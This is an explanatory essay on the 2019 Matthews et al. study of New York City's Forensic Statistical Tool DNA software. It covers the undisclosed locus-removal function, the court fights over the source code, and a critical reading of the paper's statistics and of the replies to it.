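# The Right to Confront Your Accusers: the 2019 study of New York City's forensic DNA software by Jeanna Matthews and colleagues

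## New York's DNA software and the fight to examine it

*The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), by Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, is a study of the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program that New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner (OCME) built to weigh DNA evidence in criminal cases. The authors found that an undisclosed function in the program left out part of the DNA data for 104 of the 439 test mixtures that OCME had prepared for its validation study. They concluded that the function skewed results toward implicating people whose DNA was not in the sample.

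Jeanna Matthews is a computer scientist at Clarkson University in New York State. Three of her eight co-authors also worked there, and a fourth, Mariama Njie, was at Iona College. The other four came from the courtroom side of the dispute. Nathaniel Adams, an engineer at the Ohio consulting firm Forensic Bioinformatic Services, had read FST's source code for the defense in a federal case. Dan Krane of Wright State University owns that firm. Jessica Goldthwaite and Clinton Hughes are public defenders who had already fought FST in court together. So the people who tested the program had taken a side before they began. They would probably consider that a strength of the paper, since they argue that developers design validation studies to show that a system works, and that only an adversary will look for bugs.

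### Why mixtures are hard to read

A forensic laboratory examines only a few places in the genome, called loci (singular "locus"), where a short pattern of DNA repeats a number of times that varies from person to person. That number is the allele. Everyone inherits one allele per locus from each parent, so a person might be "11, 15" at one locus and just "11" at the next, where both parents passed on the same number. OCME examined 15 loci when it used FST, so each person could have up to 30 alleles.

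With one person's DNA this works extremely well. In *People v Collins*, the Brooklyn trial judge Mark Dwyer (2015) explained why with simplified numbers. If every locus had eight equally common alleles, one unrelated person in 64 would match a suspect at one locus, and one in 4,096 at two. At fifteen loci, the odds against a chance match would be far more than a trillion to one.

When two people have handled the same gun, the test returns one pooled list of alleles that doesn't show who left which. If both people carry an 11, their contributions overlap. The analyst can sometimes separate the two profiles, either by subtracting one that is already known (the victim's, say) or because one person left much more DNA than the other. Otherwise the analyst has what Dwyer, in a 2019 opinion, *People v. Thompson*, called a "soup of alleles".

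Small samples make the problem worse. A cell holds about six picograms of DNA (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram), and the swabs from a touched handlebar or trigger may hold less than 100. The laboratory has to copy the DNA before it can read it, roughly doubling the amount in each cycle. A fragment that isn't copied in the first several cycles may never show up, an error called drop-out. In drop-in, a stray fragment, often from contamination, gets copied along with the rest and appears as an allele that no contributor carries. For its smallest samples, OCME ran 31 cycles instead of the standard 28, which gave analysts about eight times as much DNA but also produced more of both errors.

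Someone also has to decide how many people's DNA is in the mixture. In one of the cases behind *Thompson*, an OCME analyst judged that the DNA on a gun came from three people, and FST produced a figure of 52.4 million against the defendant. When OCME later ran the same mixture through the program that replaced FST, the count was four, a number neither program could handle.

Analysts used to report such mixtures in words, saying that a suspect "could be a contributor" or "could not be excluded". In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences urged that forensic conclusions rest on statistics instead. Programs that calculate these statistics for DNA mixtures are called probabilistic genotyping software, and FST was an early example.

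### The likelihood ratio

The number these programs produce is a likelihood ratio, or LR:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

E is the DNA data. Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis, for example that the suspect and one unknown person left the mixture. Hd is the alternative, that two unknown people left it. An LR above 1 supports Hp, an LR below 1 supports Hd, and an LR of exactly 1 supports neither.

People often misread an LR as the probability that the suspect contributed DNA. Pacific Standard's *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases*, a reprint of a 2017 ProPublica investigation, describes a gun as "156 times more likely than not" to carry a defendant's DNA. FST had calculated that the data were 156 times more probable if he had contributed than if he had not. If the other evidence put the odds that he had touched the gun at 1 to 1,000, an LR of 156 would raise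 the probability to about 13 percent.

The program works out an LR for each locus and multiplies them. In an invented example with four loci instead of 15, LRs of 5, 10, 0.5 and 4.3 multiply to about 108. The third locus favors the suspect and halves the total. Multiplying is valid only if the loci are independent. A member of the state panel that reviewed FST asked whether drop-out at one locus went along with drop-out at another. OCME ran extra tests and reported no consistent pattern.

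The 4.3 is worth taking apart, because it shows where a program like FST gets its power and where its critics aimed. Suppose the sample shows only an 8 at that locus, and the suspect is an "8, 12". Either his 12 dropped out, or the DNA is someone else's. O'Connor (2014), in *Probabilistic Genotyping*, a set of slides by an OCME scientist, works through exactly this case. In slightly simplified notation:

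LR = (D × C₀) / (p² × H₀ × C₀ + 2pq × D × C₀ + q² × H₁ × C₁)

The top line is the chance that one of the suspect's two alleles dropped out (D) and nothing dropped in (C₀). The bottom line adds up the chances of the different ways a stranger could have produced the same result. The stranger might be an "8, 8" with nothing missing (H₀), or have an 8 and another allele that dropped out, or have no 8, so that both alleles dropped out (H₁) and a stray 8 dropped in (C₁). Here p is how common the 8 is in the population, and q is how common all other alleles are together. With invented values of 0.1 for p, 20 percent for D, 1 percent for H₁ and 3 percent for C₁, the LR is 4.3.

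Whoever sets the drop-out rate, D, has considerable influence over the result. If D is cut from 20 percent to 1 percent and nothing else changes, the LR at this locus falls to 0.84, so the missing 12 allele counts slightly in the suspect's favor, and the total for the four loci drops from 108 to 21.

The same reasoning applies to a mixture, but with many more terms. For a two-person mixture showing three alleles at a locus, O'Connor's slides list ten possible genotypes for one unknown contributor. The denominator of the likelihood ratio has two unknown contributors, so it requires adding up a hundred pairs of genotypes at every locus, which nobody does by hand in casework.

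### How FST worked

Theresa Caragine and Adele Mitchell, two scientists at OCME, led the software's development from 2009, and outside consultants wrote most of the code. They modeled it on LoComatioN, a program from Britain's Forensic Science Service. The fullest sworn account comes from nine months of hearings in *People v Burrus*, a Brooklyn murder case, which Chun (2023) summarized. Craig O'Connor, by then the laboratory's assistant director, testified that OCME had set the rates by running more than 2,000 samples from known donors and counting how often the donors' alleles went missing or alleles that weren't theirs appeared. The rates depended on how much DNA the sample held and how many people had contributed to it, among other things.

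Most programs of this kind use the height of each allele's peak on the laboratory's readout, but FST relied on a measurement of the total DNA before copying, which its inventors acknowledged had a 30 percent margin of error. O'Connor defended the choice by saying that peak heights are also unreliable in very small samples.

He also testified that OCME had lowered its drop-out rates, believing that this made the results more conservative, meaning more favorable to the defendant. Lowering the rate does help a suspect whose alleles are missing from the sample, as in the invented example above, but it can hurt a suspect whose alleles are all present. For an "8, 8" suspect whose alleles are all present, the same cut in D raises the LR at that locus from about 21 to about 83, because it rules out many of the strangers who could have left a lone 8.

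In casework, an analyst first compared the suspect's profile with the mixture by eye. The analyst used FST only if the suspect looked like a possible contributor, entering the alleles, the amount of DNA and the number of contributors (two or three for casework mixtures). FST then calculated four LRs, one each from the allele frequencies of Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic populations, and OCME reported only the lowest. This was a safeguard, since the analyst could not know the ancestry of whoever had left the DNA.

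The report described an LR from 1 to 10 as "limited" support for the claim that the suspect had contributed DNA, 10 to 100 as "moderate", 100 to 1,000 as "strong", and anything above 1,000 as "very strong". The drop in the invented suspect's LR from 108 to 21 would have changed the label from "strong" to "moderate".

Of 511 samples in FST's first year, 36 percent had a likelihood ratio below 1. If analysts were following the rule to compare by eye first, the program's results quite often contradicted their conclusions in the suspect's favor.

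### From approval to unsealing

New York requires its public laboratories to get state approval for a new forensic method. OCME took FST to the DNA Subcommittee, a panel of scientists, four times. The subcommittee endorsed it on October 8, 2010, and the state Commission on Forensic Science approved it on December 7.

Casework began on April 7, 2011 and stopped the next day, when a case came back with a negative LR, which is mathematically impossible. A programmer making unrelated changes had accidentally deleted a few words of code. OCME restored the code, and Mitchell added the safeguard that Matthews and colleagues later tested. Matthews and colleagues put FST's return in June 2011, but according to an OCME affidavit quoted in ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, the laboratory resumed casework in July.

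The laboratory estimated that it used FST in about 1,350 cases over the next five and a half years. Few of them went to trial. Defense lawyers told ProPublica that most clients with a bad FST result pleaded guilty, and Eric Rosenbaum, a Queens prosecutor, called the tool "devastating in court".

OCME refused lawyers' requests to see the source code, saying it was proprietary, and state judges would not order it to hand the program over, even under a protective order that would have kept the contents secret. In the *Collins* litigation, which ran from 2012 to 2014, the Legal Aid Society did obtain the data from OCME's validation study, but on paper, so the defense team had to scan and partly transcribe them. Dwyer excluded the FST results from that case, though most New York judges continued to admit FST results. O'Connor testified that OCME had shared the software with a scientist at Penn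 State around 2014 and with another at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither managed to install it.

Hughes could not get the program, so he decided to rebuild it. According to Richard Torres, his former Legal Aid colleague, Hughes wrote an open-source program called reQBT with help from college interns in mathematics and computer science. It was meant to perform the same calculations as FST. When they ran it on the validation data, the two programs agreed in many cases and disagreed in some. The team checked its own code repeatedly but could not find the reason, and the mismatches alone did not show which program was wrong. Torres gave no count of the mismatches, so it is hard to say how serious they looked at the time.

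Kevin Johnson, a Bronx man, faced gun charges in federal court after police found two pistols stuffed in socks beside a refrigerator. FST gave LRs of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. Johnson's lawyers, Christopher Flood and Sylvie Levine, asked for the source code. The government refused, as usual, but Judge Valerie Caproni became the first judge to order OCME to produce it. ProPublica dates the order to June 2016 and ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* to July. An accompanying protective order barred the lawyers and experts from discussing what they found.

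Adams read the code for the defense. He reported that the program dropped data from its calculations in ways its users might not know about, and wrote in an affidavit that the correctness of its behavior "should be seriously questioned". OCME dismissed his criticisms as a matter of style. The court never settled the dispute, because prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence days before the hearing on whether to admit it. Johnson still pleaded guilty, in May 2017, and was sentenced to 28 months.

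OCME had already told its clients in September 2016 that it would use STRmix, a commercial program, from January 1, 2017. The announcement came a few months after Caproni's order, but OCME had a separate reason to switch. From 2017 the national DNA database required 20 loci instead of 13. OCME's existing test kit could not supply them, and keeping FST would have meant validating it again for a new kit. Timothy Kupferschmid, the chief of laboratories, compared the change to trading in a pick-up truck that still ran well. O'Connor testified in 2022 that OCME would still run FST on samples processed with the old kit.

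Adams's findings stayed under the protective order for another year. ProPublica published its investigation with *The New York Times* on September 4, 2017. On September 25, it asked Caproni to lift the order, with help from a Yale Law School clinic. OCME did not oppose the motion. Its general counsel wrote to the judge on October 6 that the office still stood behind the science, and that redactions in the experts' affidavits had only added to misunderstanding of the code. Caproni unsealed everything in mid-October; a timeline from the University of Washington (2020) dates ProPublica's report of the ruling to October 20. ProPublica posted the source code on GitHub, the public software-sharing site, where Matthews and colleagues downloaded their copy.

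## The function that left DNA data out, and whether it had to be disclosed

The safeguard that Mitchell added to FST in 2011 is a short function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval, which Matthews and colleagues reprint in full in an appendix. Nobody disputes what it does. Buckleton and Curran testified for the prosecution in *Burrus*, while Matthews, Adams and Krane testified for the defense, but *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020) describes the same rule.

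### How the function worked

Before FST calculated an LR, the function took the loci one at a time and listed every allele that the laboratory had detected there in the sample. OCME ran its smallest samples three times, and for those the list included any allele that appeared in at least one run. The function then added up the frequencies of the listed alleles in FST's four population groups, one group after another. It marked the locus for removal as soon as the sum for any group was 0.97 or more.

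The function then deleted the marked loci from the evidence, the suspect's profile and any other known profile, such as a victim's. FST calculated the LR from the remaining loci, which had the same effect as giving each missing locus an LR of 1. The program didn't alert the analyst, so the analyst had no warning to pass on to the court.

In an invented example, the laboratory runs a sample three times. At one locus, the first and third runs show alleles 14, 15, 16 and 17, and the second shows the same four plus an 18.

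| Allele | Asian | Black | Caucasian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 18 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Only the Asian column reaches 0.97, but that removes the locus from all four LRs that FST calculates, whatever the suspect's ancestry. Without the 18, the highest sum would be 0.91 and the locus would stay. O'Connor testified in *Burrus* that running a sample three times lets analysts adjust for drop-in, since a stray allele is unlikely to appear in every run. The function made no such adjustment, so if the 18 was drop-in, the function removed the locus because of one contaminant.

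The function doesn't use the suspect's alleles to decide whether to remove a locus, but those alleles determine how the removal changes the total. In the earlier example with LRs of 5, 10, 0.5 and 4.3, removing the third locus would double the total from 108 to 215. Removing the second would cut it to about 11 and change the label from "strong" to "moderate".

### Why the frequencies added up to too much

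The frequencies of all the alleles at a locus should add up to 1, so the frequencies of those in a sample should never add up to more, but in FST they sometimes did. *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019), a conference abstract that shares several authors with the main paper, names four factors behind the removals: minimum allele frequencies, repeated runs, drop-in, and the use of four population groups.

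Most of these only push the sum closer to 1. A three-person mixture can contain six alleles at a locus even without any error, and at a locus with few common alleles, those six may account for nearly all the alleles in the population. Each extra run is another chance to detect a stray allele. Some objects in OCME's own validation study carried DNA from people who had not deliberately handled them, even though the laboratory had cleaned some of those objects with bleach and ethanol beforehand. Checking four groups also gives each locus four chances to fail.

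Minimum frequencies can push the sum past 1. A rare allele may appear in a laboratory's database once or not at all, which is too little data to estimate its frequency, so the laboratory assigns it a minimum. Suppose the frequencies of four common alleles add up to 0.98 in a population, and a mixture also shows two rare alleles with true frequencies of 0.002 each. The correct sum is 0.984, but if the minimum is 0.02, the program gets 1.02.

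That is a problem for a program that has to calculate the combined frequency of all the undetected alleles, called q in O'Connor's formula. If it subtracts 1.02 from 1, q is −0.02, and any term that contains q can turn negative. This could have produced a negative LR like the one that stopped casework in April 2011. Removing any locus whose total came near 1 prevented negative frequencies, and Matthews and colleagues think OCME added the function as a workaround for other problems in the program. OCME could instead have kept the locus by rescaling the frequencies to add up to 1, or at least had the program warn the analyst.

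### Pen B

Adams and the other defense experts found the function in 2016, once they had the code. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (Buckleton, Bright and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest published account of how they found it, relying heavily on an email from Adams. John Buckleton, a New Zealand forensic scientist, helped develop STRmix, the program that replaced FST.

The defense team re-ran some of the mixtures from OCME's validation study on its copy of FST. For "pen B", presumably one of the handled objects, Adams wrote that the result "didn't match the LR reported in OCME's validation study". It also didn't match an independent reproduction of the calculation, possibly the one Hughes had built. The team traced the difference to CheckFrequencyForRemoval, which didn't exist when OCME finished its validation study. The team's copy included the function because the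 court had ordered OCME to hand over a later version of the program.

For pen B the function had removed three loci, known as D3, D13 and D16 after the chromosomes they sit on. Buckleton and colleagues take the LRs that these loci should have had from Adams's declaration:

0.53 × 3.13 × 1.33 ≈ 2.2

Restoring the three loci would make the overall LR about 2.2 times as high. So the function had weakened the evidence against the person compared with pen B, and in that sense it erred in a defendant's favor. But if D3 had been the only locus to reach the threshold, the function would have nearly doubled the LR, strengthening the evidence instead.

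A factor of 2.2 is small for a program that produced LRs in the millions, though it could move a result near a boundary from one verbal label to the next. Pen B is better evidence that the program had changed than that the change hurt anyone. The defense now knew that the version OCME used in casework could give a different answer on the same sample than the version it had validated.

### Whether OCME should have reported the change

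Eugene Lien, an assistant director at OCME, said in a June 2017 affidavit that the modification "did not affect the methodology of the program" and so did not have to go to the Commission on Forensic Science or its DNA Subcommittee. Matthews and colleagues quote the affidavit.

The word "methodology" matters because New York Executive Law's *Powers and Duties of the Commission* (2017) has the commission approve laboratories "for the performance of specific forensic methodologies". On a narrow reading, FST's methodology is its general approach of comparing two hypotheses, allowing for drop-out and drop-in at rates OCME had measured, and multiplying the results across loci. The function left this approach unchanged. But if the methodology also includes which data go into the calculation, the function changed it whenever it removed a locus.

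There is also a scientific case for treating the function as minor. When the detected alleles make up 97 percent of the alleles in a population, about 94 percent of people (0.97 × 0.97) have both of their alleles among those detected. Such a locus usually does little to distinguish a suspect from a stranger, and the three LRs for pen B were all fairly close to 1. But if an innocent suspect is among the other 6 percent, the locus may be some of the best evidence in their favor, because at least one of their alleles is missing from it, and the function would have discarded it.

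OCME tested the change before going back to casework. According to Adams and colleagues, the laboratory ran a "performance check" in 2011 that compared likelihood ratios from before and after the modification for 12 samples. Two of the samples each lost one locus. In 2013 OCME added four more samples to the check, none of which lost a locus.

This helps OCME in one respect, since its staff had done some testing before putting the code into use. But the function affected two of the 12 samples, or one in six, which is roughly in line with the 104 of 439 validation mixtures that Matthews and colleagues later found to be affected. It was clearly not limited to rare cases. OCME could also learn very little from two samples with one missing locus each about how large the changes might get or which way they would usually go. Pen B lost three loci. OCME had all 439 validation mixtures on file with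 the original LRs, and rerunning them would have answered most of these questions. That would have been tedious, because FST worked through a web browser and couldn't process samples in bulk. Matthews and colleagues had to write their own scripts to do it.

Their case for disclosure relies partly on how many mixtures were affected. They write that it is hard to see how OCME could have considered the change too minor to disclose. This doesn't quite answer Lien, who had argued that the methodology was the same, and a correction to a program can alter a great many results without being a new method. (If OCME had found a typing error in its table of allele frequencies, fixing it might have changed every LR that FST produced.)

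Their other, stronger argument is that the function contradicted what OCME had described in sworn testimony and peer-reviewed publications. FST was supposed to use all 15 loci. OCME's scientists published their validation study in 2012, and Mitchell testified about FST in the *Collins* hearing in May 2013, both well after the function was in place. Buckleton and colleagues, who do not object to FST in general, agree that neither the publication nor the validation materials mentioned the function. One sentence in the 2012 paper would have been enough for defense lawyers to know what to ask about, and it would not have revealed any trade secrets. Mitchell explained the 0.97 rule under oath in November 2017, in the federal case *United States v. Jones*, but the source code was already public by then.

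The timing makes the omission look worse. Matthews and colleagues infer from OCME's records that every case after the April 2011 shutdown went through the modified program. If they are right, the version the state had approved was in use for about a day. The modified version served some fifty jurisdictions for more than five years.

OCME had also taken a modification to the state before. In 2005 it wanted to start using the extra copying cycles for very small samples. In testimony that Chun summarized, O'Connor described this high-sensitivity method as a modification of an existing technique. The laboratory still presented it to the DNA Subcommittee twice, and the commission approved it that December. The comparison is imperfect because the extra cycles came with new rules for interpreting the results, and OCME spent about four years validating them. Even so, the fact that the method was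 a modification had not been a sufficient reason to skip the commission.

In 2014 the commission also asked whether OCME had changed its high-sensitivity procedures since 2005, and whether validation studies supported any changes. The subcommittee visited the laboratory twice that August and concluded that there had been no "substantive changes". Nobody seems to have asked the same questions about FST, which had been running with the function for three years by then.

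So Lien's reading of the law is defensible, but it covers only the duty to get approval. It doesn't explain why OCME left the function out of its published description of the program, or why FST gave its users no warning. Defendants needed to know about the function whether or not the commission had to vote on it.

Matthews and colleagues write that they found "no evidence of a deliberate attempt to disadvantage the defense", and they blame a willingness to put in "sloppy fixes" without considering how these might affect defendants. The code supports them. In a comment at the top of the function, a programmer wrote that it "removes the allelles from calculation" when the frequencies add up to more than 0.97. The description is slightly inaccurate, since the function removes the whole locus and also does so at exactly 0.97, but someone trying to hide the removal would not have described it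 so openly. Buckleton and colleagues make the same point.

### The complaint and three letters

On September 1, 2017, a group of defense lawyers that included Flood, one of Johnson's attorneys, wrote to Catherine Leahy Scott, the state's Inspector General. ProPublica reported that they asked her to investigate the laboratory and the thousands of past cases that had relied on FST or on high-sensitivity testing. By then, a former member of the forensic commission had testified that he had been wrong to approve the two methods, according to The Justice Gap, an online magazine about law. Flood had told Caproni in August that Adams's critique "affects every result that has ever been produced by that software". That was an exaggeration, at least for this function, which affected only about a quarter of the validation mixtures.

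The main source for what happened to the complaint is *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration*, a New Jersey prosecution filing by Suarez and Elson from February 2021. The case, *State v. Pickett*, concerned a different program, TrueAllele. An appeals court had ordered the prosecutors to hand over TrueAllele's source code, and had mentioned the Legal Aid Society's description of FST as a cautionary tale. The prosecutors wanted to show that nobody had discredited FST, so they had a strong incentive to present the responses to the complaint favorably.

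The DNA Subcommittee wrote to Scott on December 4, 2017. Suarez and Elson call the letter detailed and quote its finding of "no merit in the allegations regarding the OCME's scientific processes". This is the best evidence on OCME's side of the dispute, because the subcommittee was one of the two bodies that OCME had not told about the change, and its members could have used the letter to say if they felt misled. However, they were judging a program that the subcommittee had endorsed in 2010, although its membership changes over time. The finding that the prosecutors quote is also about OCME's science. The brief cites no subcommittee finding on whether OCME should have reported the function, even if it was scientifically tolerable.

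ANAB, the national board that accredits OCME, wrote to Scott on January 16, 2018. According to the prosecutors, ANAB found the allegations of the Legal Aid Society and the Federal Defenders unfounded. The prosecutors don't quote its reasoning, so it is unclear from their summary whether ANAB examined the function, the 12-sample check, or only the laboratory's general compliance with its standards.

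Meanwhile, in *Jones*, a federal case involving DNA from a glove, O'Connor and Mitchell had testified for the government, and the defense had called Adams and Eli Shapiro, a former OCME biologist, according to the appeals court's opinion on FindLaw. Adams testified about pen B. The trial judge admitted the FST result anyway, and in 2020 the appeals court found no error in that. But the judge had to decide whether FST was reliable and accepted enough for a jury to hear about it, not what OCME had to disclose to the state commission in 2011.

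Scott replied to the head of the state's Division of Criminal Justice Services on February 20, 2018. In two sentences, Scott said the office would not open an investigation and offered to answer questions. Scott gave no reason for the decision. Suarez and Elson write that Scott declined "as a result of the information received" from the subcommittee and ANAB, which may well be true.

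## What the paper measured, and whether the function worked against innocent people

When the Inspector General declined to investigate in February 2018, nobody had published a comparison of FST's results with and without the function. Matthews and colleagues published one in 2019. They ran separate tests on people whose DNA was in OCME's validation mixtures, to represent the guilty, and people whose DNA was not, to represent the innocent.

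### How they tested it

Matthews and colleagues took version 2.5 of FST from the public code and ran every comparison twice, once with CheckFrequencyForRemoval on and once with it off. The "off" version stands in for the program the state approved in 2010, whose code nobody has released. It may differ from that program in other ways, because O'Connor testified in *Burrus*, according to Chun, that OCME released two more versions of FST after casework began, and those could contain other changes. The paper doesn't report whether the "off" version reproduced the LRs that OCME had recorded in its validation study, which would have been a useful check.

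There is also no correct LR to compare either version's results with, because different reasonable models give different LRs even when a laboratory knows exactly whose DNA went into a mixture. The test can only show how far apart the two versions' LRs were, and whether each version gave an LR above 1 for people whose DNA was in the mixture and below 1 for people whose DNA was not.

For the first set, the authors compared all 439 mixtures with their known contributors, which made 1,245 comparisons. For the second, they compared each of 40 mixtures that had lost loci with 700 people from a national DNA data set, which made 28,000 comparisons. They chose the 40 to cover a range of conditions. Twelve were two-person mixtures and 28 were three-person, the amount of DNA ranged from 15 to 575 picograms, and OCME had used the extra copying cycles on 23.

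### The known contributors

The 104 mixtures that lost at least one locus made up 23.7 percent of the total, but the share in real cases could be higher or lower. OCME made its mixtures from a fairly small group of people (85 according to its validation paper, about 61 by the count of Shapiro, the former OCME biologist), so a few people with unusual alleles could have triggered the function repeatedly.

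The verbal label changed in 36 of the 1,245 comparisons, or 2.9 percent. That percentage is low partly because the function had no effect on 335 of the mixtures, so their labels could not have changed. The other 104 mixtures had two or three contributors each, so they account for between 208 and 312 comparisons. The label changed in roughly one in nine to one in six of those comparisons.

Of the 36 changes, 24 weakened the evidence against the person and 12 strengthened it. A real contributor's LR fell from above 1 to below 1 in three comparisons and rose from below 1 to above 1 in one. So for people who had left DNA, the function mostly erred in the defendant's favor. It made little difference to how often FST missed a contributor, giving them an LR below 1. This happened in 255 comparisons with the function off and 257 with it on, about a fifth of the total each time.

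### The non-contributors

The paper's most serious claim, made in its abstract, is that the function "skewed results toward false inclusion" for people whose DNA was not in the sample.

The evidence for this is a scatter plot of the non-contributors' LRs, with values calculated without the function on one axis and values calculated with it on the other. The plot includes all four LRs that FST calculates for each comparison, so it represents 112,000 pairs of values. Points above the diagonal are LRs that the function raised, and Matthews and colleagues write that the results lean toward higher LRs. They don't count the points on each side of the line or say how much the function typically changed an LR.

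An appendix to the paper has a table of the same 28,000 comparisons, sorted by verbal label. It uses only the lowest of the four LRs, as OCME's reports did. Its totals are as follows, with the labels applied in mirror image to LRs below 1:

| LR | Label | Function off | Function on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | Very strong support for inclusion | 1 | 1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | Strong | 0 | 1 |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | 4 | 7 |
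| 1 to 10 | Limited | 18 | 14 |
| Exactly 1 | Inconclusive | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 | Limited support for exclusion | 32 | 31 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | Moderate | 74 | 68 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | Strong | 151 | 120 |
| Below 0.001 | Very strong | 27,719 | 27,758 |

A false inclusion is a likelihood ratio above 1 for a non-contributor. The paper doesn't give a total for each version, but adding up the false inclusions in its table gives 23 with the function off and 23 with it on.

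The paper's text reports 115 label changes among non-contributors, or 0.4 percent, but the cells of the table add up to 116, with 43 toward inclusion and 73 toward exclusion. Five comparisons moved into false inclusion, one of them from an LR of exactly 1, and five moved out of it. Two of the five that moved out went from "limited" support for inclusion to "very strong" support for exclusion, so the function had cut those LRs by a factor of more than 1,000.

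The paper's text is unclear about these crossings. The final version reports five in and four out, then describes the five as "four individuals". (That could be right if one person crossed over in two mixtures, but the paper doesn't say so.) In an earlier version for the conference, Matthews and colleagues reported four in and five out. That agrees with the table, which is the same in both versions, if the case that started at exactly 1 doesn't count as an exclusion. The earlier abstract also made no claim about a skew. Its stated aim was only to "quantify the impact of the change". The text of that version made the more careful claim that the function had discarded information helpful to the defense in many cases, and the table doesn't undermine it.

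The final version also reports a false-inclusion rate of 0.08 percent and notes that this is higher than the 0.03 percent in OCME's validation study. The function doesn't explain the difference, because the rate was also 0.08 percent (23 out of 28,000) with the function off. OCME's figure came from 163 false inclusions in more than half a million comparisons, covering the whole range of validation mixtures. The paper's 40 mixtures each contained nearly all the alleles found in at least one population group. A stranger is more likely to fit a mixture like that by chance, whichever version of the program is used.

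The table does give some support to Matthews and colleagues' claim, though. The number of false inclusions stayed at 23, but the number labeled "moderate" or higher rose from five with the function off to nine with it on. Among the comparisons where at least one version gave an LR above 1, 11 labels moved toward inclusion and seven toward exclusion. These are the changes most likely to matter to a jury. But 11 against seven is weak evidence, especially because the same 40 mixtures and 700 people recur throughout the data.

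### How the plot and the table can both be right

Consider a three-person mixture that shows six alleles at one locus, with frequencies of 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. These add up to 1, so the function removes the locus. If there is no drop-out or drop-in, three people can produce six alleles only if each of them carries two different ones and no two people share any. For a suspect with alleles *a* and *b*, the LR is:

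LR = (4! × p_c × p_d × p_e × p_f) / (6! × p_a × p_b × p_c × p_d × p_e × p_f) = 1 / (30 × p_a × p_b)

The top line is the chance that two strangers would supply the other four alleles, and the bottom line is the chance that three strangers would supply all six. A suspect with the two rarest alleles gets an LR of 13.3, because both would be unlikely to turn up in the mixture by chance. A suspect with the two most common alleles gets 0.53, because the other two contributors would have to supply both of the rare ones. Removing the locus divides the first suspect's total LR by about 13 and nearly doubles the second's.

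A third kind of suspect carries two copies of the same allele, as about 21 percent of people would at this locus. Such a person can't have been one of the three contributors unless something went wrong in the laboratory, so the locus is good evidence for the defense, but the function discards it.

Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues (2019), in *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool*, found the same dependence on rarity in a much fuller study. They built a near clone of FST and applied it to simulated three-person mixtures with five or six alleles at a locus. Removing the locus was usually conservative for suspects with rare alleles and often not conservative for suspects with common ones. On average, it was conservative at six-allele loci but not at five-allele loci. Given these findings, the mixed result for pen B is to be expected. The study covered only single loci,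 so it doesn't show how often a whole profile would end up under a different label.

Although the direction of the change depends on the suspect, the plot would still lean upward for non-contributors. Any locus that helps to separate contributors from strangers will, on average, lower a stranger's LR and raise a contributor's, at least on the logarithmic scale that the paper's plots use. Removing the locus reverses some of both effects. Matthews and colleagues describe this pattern when they write that the results "skew towards inaccuracy", with real contributors moving down and non-contributors moving up. Removing useful data at random would produce much the same pattern.

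Most of that upward movement doesn't change the label. Of the 28,000 comparisons, 27,705 had an LR below 0.001 in both versions. If the function raised someone's LR from one in a billion to one in a million, the point would sit well above the diagonal, but the label would still be "very strong" support for exclusion.

The few non-contributors with higher LRs are different, because a stranger can get near 1 only by sharing alleles with the mixture at most loci, probably including the ones that the function removes. O'Connor's slides also attribute the chance associations in OCME's validation study to shared alleles. For these people, removing a locus will often remove evidence against them, which would explain why the number of non-contributors with an LR above 0.001 fell from 281 to 242 when the function was on.

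The plot uses all four LRs, which could add to the difference. The function might raise three of a person's LRs and leave the lowest unchanged, which would move points on the plot without affecting the table.

So the abstract's claim is true if "toward false inclusion" means that innocent people's LRs tended to go up. But I suspect most readers would take it to mean that the function caused more false inclusions, and they would be misled.

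### What OCME and the STRmix developers replied

O'Connor responded to the paper in *Burrus*. In Chun's summary, he said its results resembled what OCME had seen in its own performance check, where LRs went slightly up or down depending on the suspect's alleles. He also pointed out that the vast majority of non-contributors in the plots still had LRs well below 1. He said nothing in the paper would have led OCME to investigate further or write a rebuttal.

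He was right about the majority, but that doesn't help a defendant who is one of the exceptions. Matthews and colleagues concede that the number of affected samples is "modest", but they argue that the people affected would have had no way of knowing. The five comparisons that became false inclusions are enough to show that this could happen.

O'Connor also testified that OCME ran 1,246 non-contributor profiles through the program after adding the function. OCME therefore did more testing than the 12-sample check alone would suggest, and it did give some thought to innocent people. Chun's summary gives no false-inclusion count from that test, so the results are hard to compare with the paper's.

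His best argument is that in casework, the analyst's first comparison by eye would have ruled out many of these non-contributors before anyone ran FST. The innocent people who remained would mostly have shared a lot of alleles with the mixture, so they would have looked more like the 281 than like the other 27,719. The function lowered the labels of the 281 more often than it raised them, but the false inclusions that became stronger are also among the 281.

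Buckleton and colleagues complain that they had to infer the effect from the paper's graphs and summary tables, but they interpret it in nearly the same way as Matthews and colleagues. They think the function tended to lower true donors' LRs when these were above 1 and to raise false donors' LRs. They call this "clearly" undesirable and say the effect looks small. Citing the results of Gasston and colleagues, they conclude that the function "does not systematically assist the prosecution".

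The two sides therefore disagree less than their language suggests. They agree that the function tended to raise innocent people's LRs, and neither has shown that it produced more false inclusions overall. Buckleton and colleagues have good reason to deny that it gave the prosecution a systematic advantage, since it also weakened the evidence against real contributors. But an innocent defendant whose LR is too high isn't helped by the function making a guilty person's LR too low in another case.

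Both sides had a stake in the answer, beyond having testified against each other in *Burrus*. Buckleton and Jo-Anne Bright, who worked on both replies, develop STRmix and have an interest in courts continuing to trust this kind of software. Hughes, who co-wrote the paper, was a defense lawyer in *Burrus*.

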